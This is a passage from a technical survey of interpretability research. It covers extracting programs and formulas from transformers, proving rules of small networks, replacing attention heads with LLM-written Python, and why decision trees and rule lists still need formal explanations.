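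In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve the training and gave the attention heads more freedom. Accuracy on ranking tokens by how often they occur rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Their largest gain, from 66.78% to 91.81%, was on a counting task called double histogram, but Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.40% on that task with the original method. Results on double histogram depend heavily on the random starting point. When Lee and colleagues trained the original kind of network from five starting points, the proportion of completely correct answers ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%. They also tried the newer training changes on frequency ranking and found no improvement.

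### Finding mistakes in the program

Friedman and colleagues report accuracy per token, which can make a poor program look good. Lee and colleagues found that the best original program for addition got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. For frequency ranking, the figures were 82.89% and 16.45%.

A program can get every whole answer right in testing and still make mistakes on other inputs. One program, which had to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, passed every sampled test. A solver then found that it fails on a list of seven 4s, where it outputs 6 at every position. The code shows that the program counts seven correctly but cannot output 7, because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on every list of one to seven numbers drawn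 from six symbols, 335,922 lists in total.

Errors in the frequency-ranking program were harder to fix. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1, but it outputs 4, 4, 1. When the program chooses the second output, one component correctly counts four 4s. Without that count, 3 would score 15.894 and 4 would score 15.797. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program outputs 4 again. A reader can follow every step of this calculation without learning why those weights make sense. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues say they explained particular errors but did not recover the whole algorithm.

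### Separating movement from arithmetic

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, a later design for tasks where the answer is a formula. Every variable is a single number. Attention heads only fetch numbers from other positions, and small networks called sub-MLPs only do arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. As in a Transformer Program, each result is stored in its own slot.

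An attention head scores positions by their contents and their distance, and training sharpens the scores until the head fetches from one position. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1 while moving from softmax, which always gives every option some weight, to sparsemax, which can give an option zero weight. For the scores 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, softmax gives 73% and 27%, while sparsemax gives 100% and 0%. Both include random noise so that training tries more options.

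To turn the trained network into code, the researchers first test whether each head always fetches from a fixed distance, such as one position back, or fetches the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. Some heads fit neither pattern, but the finished programs for these tasks did not depend on them.

The sub-MLPs need a different method. The researchers record each one's inputs and outputs, then use PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to find a formula that fits them. For example, if the inputs (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 5) give outputs of 4, 7 and 5, the formula 2u₁ + u₂ fits all three. This search is much easier than fitting a formula to a whole model because each sub-MLP has few inputs.

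Finally, they assemble the program backwards. The network's output is a weighted sum of its variables, so they drop those with tiny weights and replace each of the others with its formula or fetching rule, until only the original inputs are left. One network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, its program is:

```
v = 3.57 × (y − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61
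output = −0.56 × v + 0.17 × x + 0.17 × y
```

Multiplying this out gives almost exactly x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. With the rounded coefficients above, the four possible outputs are about 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.01.

The program is therefore exact in a weaker sense than a Transformer Program. PySR fits its formulas to recorded values, as Alaa and van der Schaar did for whole models, so how closely the formulas match those values has to be measured.

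In the main tests, the extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on dividing binary numbers by three and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. The networks for the last two tasks still had large errors after training, so there was no correct algorithm to extract. On five further tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, typical errors were below 0.01. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time), solved the same 20 tasks and binary addition, but it can't handle continuous values.

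These tests favoured the method in some ways. Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operations cannot express, and used networks with one or two layers on sequences of length 10. The limit of two inputs per sub-MLP also stopped a small network from learning to tell whether the number of 1s among the last three bits is odd. The network succeeded when each sub-MLP could read three numbers.

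### Proving a rule for every input

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) aim to prove that a network follows a rule on every input. Their networks answer questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a father or whether a path of at most six steps connects two points. The same small network runs for every person or pair of people, so it works on a family of any size. Training adjusts its weights and switches connections on or off.

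The proof uses intervals. For each value, the extractor computes a range that must contain it. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 3 and 4, then 2a − b is between −2 and 1, so its sign is unknown. If a is instead between 1 and 1.4, the range is −2 to −0.2, so the result must be negative. The extractor divides all possible inputs into cases and follows the ranges through the network for each case. It rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can't exclude a possible value.

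The network's answer is "true" when its final number is zero or more. If the whole range for a case is below zero, the answer is "false" for every input in that case. Once the sign is settled for every case, the rule is the list of cases where the answer is "true". If any range includes numbers on both sides of zero, the extractor reports that the result is undecided.

One network learned to tell whether a person has a father. It receives the strongest signal from any father on record, which is 0 if there is none and about 0.482 otherwise. Nothing else about the family affects this signal, so two cases cover every possible family tree. The network turns the signal into four numbers and keeps only their signs, as +1 or −1. Without a father, all four are +1, and the final number is

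2.3206 + 2.3226 − 4.7865 − 7.1275 − 1.1646 ≈ −8.44

With a father, the last two signs flip, and the final number is

2.3206 + 2.3226 + 4.7865 + 7.1275 − 1.1646 ≈ 15.39

The computed ranges are less than 0.001 wide and nowhere near zero, so the network answers "true" exactly when the person has a father.

The network caps its counts, so a finite number of cases covers graphs of every size. Each matching neighbour adds about 0.48 to a total that stops at 8, so any number of matching neighbours from 17 up gives the same total. The cases are each count from 0 to 16, plus "17 or more".

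A second check proves that the extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one, which is known in advance. Hara and Watanabe made ten attempts at each of 14 tasks. Both checks succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts at the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 at the four auxiliary ones. All ten attempts succeeded for "has a father", but only two did for six-step paths and only one each for identifying sisters and brothers. Of the 44 failures, 18 gave a wrong answer on some input. In the other 26, the extractor found a rule, but the second check could not handle its logical form.

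Ordinary tests would have missed some of the mistakes. Two networks that counted a point's connections made no errors in any test, but their extracted rules also required at least one non-red point in the graph, so the networks would fail on a graph where every point is red. Fewer than one graph in a million in the test data would be entirely red, because each graph had at least ten points and each point had a one-in-four chance of being red.

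The proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. They also cover only the network's answers, not how it computes them, so they establish perfect fidelity but not faithfulness. For example, the rule "x has a father" omits the seven hidden units that help compute the answer. The evidence about the steps is better when one network reuses another. In all 37 successful attempts at tasks that required reuse, the extracted rule referred to each required component, and switching off any one of them caused errors.

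An exact rule can also be too long to read at first. The raw formula for "connected to a red point" had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to one short condition. Hara and Watanabe have not tested whether people understand the simplified rules.

### What the restrictions cost

Friedman and colleagues compared their programs with ordinary transformers on larger versions of the standard tasks. The transformers did better on most of them, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The problem remains in the newer version, whose accuracy at reversing strings fell from 99.99% to 59.35% when Lai-Dang and colleagues doubled both the number of symbols and the length of the strings to 16.

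The gap was smaller on real text. On a standard test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the program scored 76.1 and the ordinary transformer 70.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On four text-classification tasks, the program scored between 3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the transformer. But the ordinary transformers were small and, apart from ready-made word vectors, learned only from each task's data. On three of the four classification tasks, a method that only counts words came within about a point of the program. These results are weak evidence of how such programs would perform on tasks that need a large language model.

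Some of the difficulty comes from the restricted operations. Lee and colleagues wrote their own programs to see what these operations could do. Their addition program needs two more layers than the numbers have digits, because each layer passes carries along. Their frequency-ranking program needs a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, where N is the length of the list and V is the number of symbols. For a list of length 8 with 6 symbols, that is about 260,000 entries, and doubling both makes it about 280 trillion. Shorter solutions may exist. Checking is also slow. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

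The restrictions do not guarantee a short program either. Huang and colleagues extracted a five-line sorting program from an ordinary transformer, while Friedman and colleagues' best sorting program has 635 lines. The comparison is rough, because one line of the shorter program can contain a large table. Still, a fully translatable network can be harder to follow than an ordinary one that happened to learn something simple.

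These drawbacks may be acceptable if people use the restricted network for the task itself. Friedman and colleagues share Rudin's aim of building models that are readable from the start, and a network that is also a program needs no surrogate. Users can measure any loss of accuracy on the task and weigh it against a readable alternative. The argument is weakest for sorting or family relations, where a programmer could write the rule directly, and more persuasive for a task like finding names, where nobody has a complete rule.

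Training a network under these restrictions doesn't explain a model that is already in use, because retraining produces a different model, which may work differently. Zhang, Bi and colleagues showed that the restrictions can change the program a network learns for finding the larger of the last two numbers. The network usually computed the answer by arithmetic when sub-MLPs were available, but without them an attention head picked out the larger number and copied it. Either program would be a reasonable hypothesis about how an unrestricted transformer does the task, but researchers would still have to test it by intervening on that transformer.

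## Replacing attention heads in language models with Python programs

Exact translation has worked for small transformers and for networks trained under restrictions. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave up exactness in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* to study ordinary language models. They had a second language model write a Python program for each attention head, measured how well the programs predicted where the heads attend, and then ran the models with programs replacing the attention of some heads.

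Mu and Andreas's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* had tried a simpler version of this approach, approximating single neurons with logical combinations of concepts. Python can express far more than these formulas, and a language model can generate a plausible program without searching through millions of bad ones.

### From attention patterns to code

For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. The weights for a whole text form a table A, with one row per token:

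A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The head computes Q and K from the previous layer's output, and each contains a list of d numbers for every token. Multiplying Q and K gives a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights. A program has to return the same table of weights from the text alone.

Hayes and colleagues studied BERT-base and GPT-2-small, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. Their procedure has five steps:

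1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record each head's weights.
2. Keep the strongest 2.5% of the weights and summarise them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that would produce similar weights for any sentence.
4. Show it the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on other sentences.
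5. Compare every head with the whole library of programs, and give it the one that fits best.

The library has 1,664 programs, one written for each head. They came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150.

One of the prompts describes a head in GPT-2's first layer, using the sentence '"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile.' For nearly every token, the head puts almost all its attention on that same token, with weights of 0.999 for "me", 0.998 for "followed" and 0.975 for "said". For the full stop, it puts 0.968 on the full stop itself and 0.022 on the exclamation mark with its closing quotation mark. A program that always put the full weight on the current token would nearly match these weights.

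Other programs use grammatical information from the software libraries spaCy and NLTK. spaCy's parser is itself a trained neural network, so a rule such as "attend to the verb that governs this word" is easy to read but relies on another black box to find the verb. The attention head can't call a parser. If it attends to that verb, earlier layers must have supplied the information it needs, and the program doesn't describe those layers.

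### The overlap score

The final score for a program is its overlap with the head, also called intersection over union:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here Â is the program's table, and the sums run over every pair of tokens. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes an earlier use of the same score to compare a neuron's activity with human labels for images.

Suppose a head's weights for one token are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). Taking the smaller number in each position gives 0.7, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.7. Taking the larger number gives 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

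The score looks low for a program that misplaced only 30% of the weight. In general, if a program misplaces a share m of the weight, the overlap is (1 − m)/(1 + m). An overlap of 90% means that about 5% of the weight is misplaced, and an overlap of 60% means that 25% is.

### How well the programs fit

With the best program in the library for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. The programs therefore misplaced roughly 18%, 15% and 12% of the attention weight. They did much better than attending to a random token or spreading the weight evenly. A few heads were matched almost perfectly, but the overlap was below 60% for a substantial fraction.

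Most of BERT's heads scored poorly. BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, while heads in the other three models can attend only to the current token and those before it. Hayes and colleagues suggest that BERT's training produces more complex attention, and that the restriction makes the other models easier to predict. The restriction also raises the other models' scores automatically. The first token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself, so every valid program gets that row right, and the second token can attend only to itself and the first. BERT's low scores are therefore weak evidence that its heads do anything more complicated than the other models' heads.

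Hayes and colleagues also suggest that programs fit larger models better because each head in a large model has a narrower job. Their other results make this doubtful. In an appendix, they report lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. They also describe Llama-3B's matches as moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 79%. When they scored each head with the program written for it, GPT-2 averaged 46% and TinyLlama 28%. If heads in TinyLlama, the larger model, had narrower jobs, they should have been easier to describe for a language model that had seen their attention.

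### Putting the programs into the model

A program that predicts a head's attention may still miss the part that affects the model's output. To test this, Hayes and colleagues replaced the head's attention table with the program's and ran the rest of the model as usual. They call this an interchange intervention, although the new values come from a program rather than from a run on another input. They started with the heads whose programs had the highest overlap and worked down.

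They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on the kind of stories used to write the programs. If a model had given the right next token a probability of 50%, a rise of that size would lower that probability to 43%. When simple patterns based on position replaced the heads instead, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5% of the replacements.

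Hayes and colleagues also gave the models six multiple-choice tests covering science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. They found no significant loss of accuracy after replacing up to 30–40% of the heads. The questions are unlike children's stories, so the programs seem to work beyond the kind of text they were based on. But each test had only 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so a loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

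To test whether any reasonable-looking attention would have worked, Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into categories, such as those that attend to the first token and those that follow grammar. They then replaced 25% of heads, giving each a random program from a wrong category. TinyLlama scored 25.5% on two science tests where guessing gets about 25%, and Llama-3B scored 32.3% and 25.7%.

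So the choice of program matters a great deal. Hayes and colleagues warn that the average attention patterns in different categories overlap more than they had intended. If anything, this overlap should make the wrong programs less harmful, so it doesn't explain the poor results.

### Comparing replacement with deletion

A wrong program removes what a head contributes and also feeds the rest of the model information from the wrong places. The model might therefore do badly with a wrong program and well with a right one even if it didn't need the head.

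Deleting a head would test whether the model needs it. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many heads can be removed from a model altogether. If the first heads replaced are of this kind, replacing them would do little harm even if their programs were poor, so a program should get credit only where it does clearly better than deletion.

Some well-predicted heads might be dispensable because they attend mainly to the first token. Many of GPT-2's heads are best matched by programs that do this. Later tokens can't affect what GPT-2 computes at the first token, so a head that attended only to that token would add the same numbers at every position, however the text continued. It would be easy to predict but would carry no information about the rest of the sentence.

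Some models answered slightly more questions correctly after the first few replacements, and Hayes and colleagues think this may resemble pruning unneeded heads. They still want to explain heads that a model doesn't need, because earlier work suggests that such heads can reveal how the model will generalise. That is a good reason to study these heads, but replacing them can't show whether the explanations are right, because the model can work without them.

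They also found that replacing a head with a program raises perplexity less when the overlap between them is higher. Across pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between overlap and the rise in perplexity was stronger than 0.9 in every model. They take this as evidence that overlap is a good way to choose programs. But if the heads with the highest overlap are often the ones that matter least to a model, that could explain some of the correlation, because replacing them would raise perplexity only slightly even when the program misses something.

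Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, compared replacement with deletion for feed-forward layers. They replaced some of these layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with formulas found by symbolic regression. Each layer reads and writes 1,536 numbers per token, too many for the search, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. Starting with the layers whose replacement did least damage, it rose as follows:

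| Layers replaced | Rise with formulas | Rise with layers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 |

The first formulas prevented only about a fifth of the damage that deletion would have caused. Once ten layers had been replaced, the formulas prevented about half, so they had captured something the model uses. But the model was much worse by then. The formulas failed completely for one layer near the start. Replacing that layer alone raised perplexity by almost 2,000, although compressing its inputs and outputs while still running the layer raised it by less than 5.

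Tan and colleagues mainly wanted a faster model, and replacing seven layers made it 19% faster. The formulas would be hard to read as explanations in any case, because each variable is a mixture of all 1,536 original numbers.

### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Attention weights determine which tokens a head takes information from. Separate parts of the head determine what information it takes and adds to the current position. In the small language model that *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes, each head has four weight matrices of equal size. Two produce Q and K, which determine the attention pattern, and the other two produce what the head adds to the current position.

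Hayes and colleagues write programs that reproduce only a head's attention pattern. When they "replace" a head, the original network still computes what to take from each token. They write that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model can often do without its own computation of where those heads attend. The programs show which tokens a head draws on, but not whether it copies them, suppresses them or looks up some fact about them.

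The gap also makes overlap less informative than it seems. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token and 5% on a person's name, while the program puts all of it on the first token. The overlap is 0.95/1.05, or about 90%. Now suppose the first token has a value of 0 and the name has a value of 20. The head outputs 0.05 × 20 = 1, but with the program's weights it outputs 0, so its entire contribution is lost despite the high overlap.

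Hayes and colleagues note that many of Llama-3B's heads look similar because they attend mainly to the first token, but that they occasionally do something else. If they rarely do so in children's stories, the overlap and perplexity on those stories will reveal little about this other behavior. Comparing the head's output with and without the program would be a better test than comparing attention weights.

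### Programs written for a different head

The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for another head. This was true of 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%).

Hayes and colleagues attribute this to some programs being general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, since heads in the same model often behave alike, and a slightly better program for the same behaviour would be enough to displace the original. It would also mean fewer programs to read, because a few could describe hundreds of heads.

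In TinyLlama, replacing each head's own program with the best one in the library raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%, which cuts the misplaced attention weight from about 56% to 20%. The language model had seen a summary of each head's attention but usually described it poorly. Only one TinyLlama head kept its own program, about as many as chance would predict if every program written for the model's heads were equally likely to be the best match for any given head. In GPT-2, six of the 144 heads kept theirs, which is better than chance but still few.

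Most of the fit therefore comes from selection. The selected programs may still be right, but a reader can't assume that every detail in them describes the head. For example, a program written to describe how one head follows dialogue might be selected for another head only because both heads usually attend to the first token. Its details about dialogue would then be irrelevant to the second head. One way to check is to choose sentences on which a head's best-fitting programs disagree and see which program matches the head's attention.

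Better programs may also be possible. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, could revise each program only once. Hayes and colleagues expect that more rounds of revision and stronger feedback would help with the heads that the programs still fit poorly.

### Equations for what a model stores

Other researchers have looked for symbolic structure in the lists of numbers that pass between a model's components. A list that simply added up the words in a sentence would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models avoid this by combining each word with its role, and approximate the model's numbers with the equation

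W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers representing a word, and rᵢ is a list representing its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table. If "cats" is (1, 2), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then the table for "cats" as the subject has 1 and 2 in the first column and zeros in the second. When "cats" is the object, the columns are swapped. W and b convert the sum of these tables into the form the model uses.

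McCoy and colleagues fitted the numbers in this equation to seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-2-XL. When they replaced some of a model's internal values with the equation's output, the model's behaviour changed little. They also used the equation to edit those values. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" so that it described the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

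This is stronger evidence than a small rise in perplexity, because the equation predicted a specific change in behaviour that deleting an unneeded component could not have produced. It also worked for combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. However, only the equation's general form is easy to read, since each word and role is still represented by a list of fitted numbers. The equation also describes what the model stores but not the steps that put it there.

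### Programs for whole behaviours

If the aim is only to predict what a language model will answer, the program can ignore the inside of the model. Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy houses with various prices, sizes and distances from a school. A short program agreed with it on 87% of new cases:

```
if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2:
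    answer yes
else:
    answer no
```

For a second task, picking a favourite from two numbers, the program always chose the second number and agreed with Gemini 72% of the time. Tey and Jiang make no claim about Gemini's internal steps. Even if the house program only summarises Gemini's answers, it needs to be compared with always answering "no", which could also score well if Gemini rejected most of the houses. The favourite-number result could be checked by swapping the numbers in each pair and asking Gemini again.

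Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a language model's arithmetic. For Llama-3.2-1B's multiplication of two three-digit numbers, their search preferred

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

to plain x₀ × x₁, which was also among the candidates. They read the extra term as a sign of systematic errors. It may be, but the search could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, so a sine might appear simply because it was the handiest way to fit some irregular mistakes.

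*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes that people and AI models make on ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. A language model made small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept only the edited programs that produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or an AI model had drawn. They could reproduce about half of the people's wrong answers and about half of the AI models' wrong answers.

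The programs suggest that people often settle for a simpler rule than the right one. On one set of puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs. LeGris and colleagues' method tends to shorten programs anyway, so they also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened the programs by only 5%. That makes the general pattern believable, but individual cases are less certain because a typical human mistake had two different programs that reproduced it.

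When a network was built from a program, language models can recover that program exactly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the weights into Python, without being able to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network tracks the ball and ignores the bricks.

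That network was unusually easy to read, since only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could identify from the weights where things were on the board, but mostly not how the games worked.

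## Why a readable model may still need explaining

Rudin would avoid the problems of surrogates by using a decision tree or rule list to make the predictions directly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that such models need explaining too, because a person can read every line of a tree and still not see why it made a particular prediction.

### What counts as a reason

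For a nineteen-year-old man with one prior offence, the re-arrest tree checks whether he has more than three prior offences, whether he is 18 to 20, and whether he is male, then predicts arrest. His age and sex are enough to determine the prediction, because the tree predicts arrest for every nineteen-year-old man, whatever his record. But someone who read the reason off this path would also mention his record.

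Marques-Silva and Ignatiev want the answer to "why this prediction?" to be a sufficient and irreducible set of features. A set is sufficient if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. It is irreducible if leaving out any one of the features would break this guarantee. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find such a set by inspecting the model, without automated help.

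Let κ be the model, v the input, c = κ(v) the prediction, and F the set of all combinations of feature values. A set of features S is sufficient if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any one of them were removed. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so one pass through the features is enough to find an abductive explanation. The pass starts with the full set and drops each feature if those still in the set are sufficient without it.

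A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not a different prediction?" It is a set of features T whose values someone could change to alter the prediction while leaving everything else alone:

for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in T, and κ(x) ≠ c

Again, every feature in the set must be necessary.

Now suppose the man has five prior offences. The prediction has two abductive explanations, because his record alone is enough to guarantee it, and so are his age and sex together. Changing the prediction requires changing his record and either his age or his sex, so the contrastive explanations are the pair of record and age and the pair of record and sex.

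This is an example of a general duality. The contrastive explanations are exactly the irreducible sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation, and vice versa. If a set of fixed features shared none with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation could still change, and doing so could change the prediction.

The definitions depend only on the model's predictions, so the tree and the equivalent CORELS rule list have the same two abductive explanations for this man, although they reach the prediction by different steps. An abductive explanation is exact about what guarantees a prediction, but it doesn't show the model's steps.

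### Five questions where two would do

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's main example is a tree that Rudin and two colleagues published in a paper on finding optimal trees. It predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe by checking which of five squares X holds:

```
if X holds the centre (1): predict win
else if X holds the top left (2):
    if X holds the bottom left (4) or top right (5): predict win
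    else: predict no win
else if X does not hold the bottom right (3): predict no win
else if X holds the bottom left (4): predict win
else if X holds the top right (5): predict win
else: predict no win
```

In the input (0,0,1,0,1), X holds the bottom right and the top right but none of the other three squares. The path tests all five features and ends in "win", but features 3 and 5 alone guarantee that prediction, as the eight combinations of the other three features show. In four of them, X holds the centre, and the tree predicts a win at once. In two more, X holds the top left but not the centre, and the tree predicts a win because X holds the top right. In the last two, X holds neither the centre nor the top left, and the tree predicts a win because X holds the bottom right and either the bottom left or, if not, the top right.

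Both features are necessary. If X loses the top right, the input becomes (0,0,1,0,0) and the tree predicts no win. If X loses the bottom right instead, the tree also predicts no win.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think most people would not see this by looking at the tree, but they did not test anyone. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that every contrastive explanation comes from one of the tree's paths. A person can therefore find these explanations by hand, by listing the paths that end in the other prediction and noting where each one conflicts with the input. Here, three paths end in "no win", and they conflict with the input on feature 3, on feature 5, and on features 2 and 5. Changing feature 5 alone is enough, so the pair is unnecessary and the contrastive explanations are {3} and {5}. By duality, {3, 5} is the only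 abductive explanation.

This takes a minute or two for a tree with three paths. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe the bookkeeping as too hard for the average person, which is more plausible for a tree with hundreds of leaves.

### When the rule that fires is not a reason

In a tree, the path is always sufficient, even if it is longer than necessary. In a rule list, the rule that fires may not be sufficient, because it applies only after all the earlier rules have failed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this list:

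```
if x1 and x3:               predict 1
else if x2 and x4 and x6:   predict 0
else if not x1 and x3:      predict 1
else if x4 and x6:          predict 0
else if not x1 and not x3:  predict 1
else if x6:                 predict 0
else:                       predict 1
```

For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1), the second rule fires and the list predicts 0. The values x2 = x4 = x6 = 1 are not enough to explain this prediction, because if x1 and x3 were also 1, the first rule would fire and the list would predict 1.

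Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give features 3, 4 and 6 as the correct reason for the prediction. As long as feature 3 is 0, the first and third rules cannot fire, and as long as features 4 and 6 are 1, either the second or the fourth rule predicts 0. This reason leaves out feature 2, which the second rule tested when it fired, and includes feature 3, which that rule doesn't test. It also depends on the fourth rule, which the model never reached.

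Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a procedure that a person could follow by hand. The person takes the features in the rule that fired and then, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, adds the first feature that stopped it from firing. The resulting set is always sufficient. In their example it is {1, 2, 4, 6}, which is also irreducible, although they don't mention this. They conjecture that for any fixed procedure of this kind, someone could construct a list on which it leaves in a redundant feature.

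The re-arrest list passes the test for every arrest it predicts. All three of its rules predict arrest, so an earlier rule can't overturn a later one, and whichever rule fires is a sufficient and irreducible reason. The equivalent tree fails the test for the nineteen-year-old with one prior offence, so a model's comprehensibility can depend on how it is written.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for conditions under which people can find the reasons for a prediction by hand in an unordered set of rules. The main requirement is that two rules with different predictions never fire on the same input. For the reasons to be irreducible, the rules must also contain no redundant conditions. A solver can check for conflicting rules and redundant conditions, and they found that well-known tools for learning rules produce sets with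 one or both problems.

### How much redundancy there is

Izza and colleagues prove that a path through a decision tree can test every feature when one would be enough. Suppose a model predicts danger if any of ten alarms is ringing. A tree has to test the alarms one at a time. If only the last one is ringing, the path contains nine silent alarms and one ringing alarm, though the ringing alarm alone is enough to predict danger. Testing the alarms in a different order only changes which one comes last. They also prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy, and they found redundant paths in textbook examples and in provably optimal trees.

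In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested trees built by two learning tools, ITI and Interpretable AI, and rule lists built by a third, CN2, all from public data sets. For each input, they started with the explanation a person might read off the model, which was the path for a tree and roughly the result of the procedure above for a list. A program then removed conditions until the explanation was irreducible, and they recorded the share of conditions removed.

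In the data sets with the most redundancy, redundancy averaged about 60% across inputs for Interpretable AI's trees and about 50% for the rule lists. It was even higher for ITI's trees. Many data sets had some inputs whose explanations contained nothing redundant, while for other inputs the program could remove 80% or more of the explanation. The program stopped at the first irreducible explanation it found, so comparing against the shortest possible explanations could only have raised these figures.

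Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also looked at a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease. One path to a positive diagnosis has 19 tests, but at least 10 are redundant, so a doctor would need to take in at most nine. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found the redundant tests by hand, because they could not get the tree in a form that their software could read. Specialists, at least, can therefore shorten an explanation a good deal by inspecting the tree.

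### Why "why not?" can be hard

Before looking for a contrastive explanation, someone might ask whether any change to the input would change the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that this question is NP-complete for rule lists. A suggested change is easy to check by running the list, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a change, or rules one out, for every list. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution.

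The proof starts from one of those problems, satisfiability. The input is a set of clauses such as "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev turn the clauses into a rule list with one extra variable, z. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
if z and not a and not b and not c:  predict 0
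else if z and a and not b and c:     predict 0
(one such rule for every other clause)
else if z:                           predict 1
else:                                predict 0
```

Each of the first rules fires when z is true and its clause is false. If z is false, the list predicts 0. Changing the prediction to 1 requires making z true without any of these rules firing, so every clause must be true. Any method that can always determine whether this prediction can change can therefore also determine whether the clauses have a solution.

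Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer "why not?" questions about rule lists, but this is too strong for short lists. Anyone can see how to change a prediction of the three-rule re-arrest list, and NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as lists grow. NP-completeness does suggest that no way of reading rule lists will be quick on all of them. Trees are easier, because comparing paths finds every contrastive explanation in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. Rewriting a list as a tree doesn't solve the problem, though, since a tree that asks about one feature at a time can be far larger than the list.

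### Isn't the path enough?

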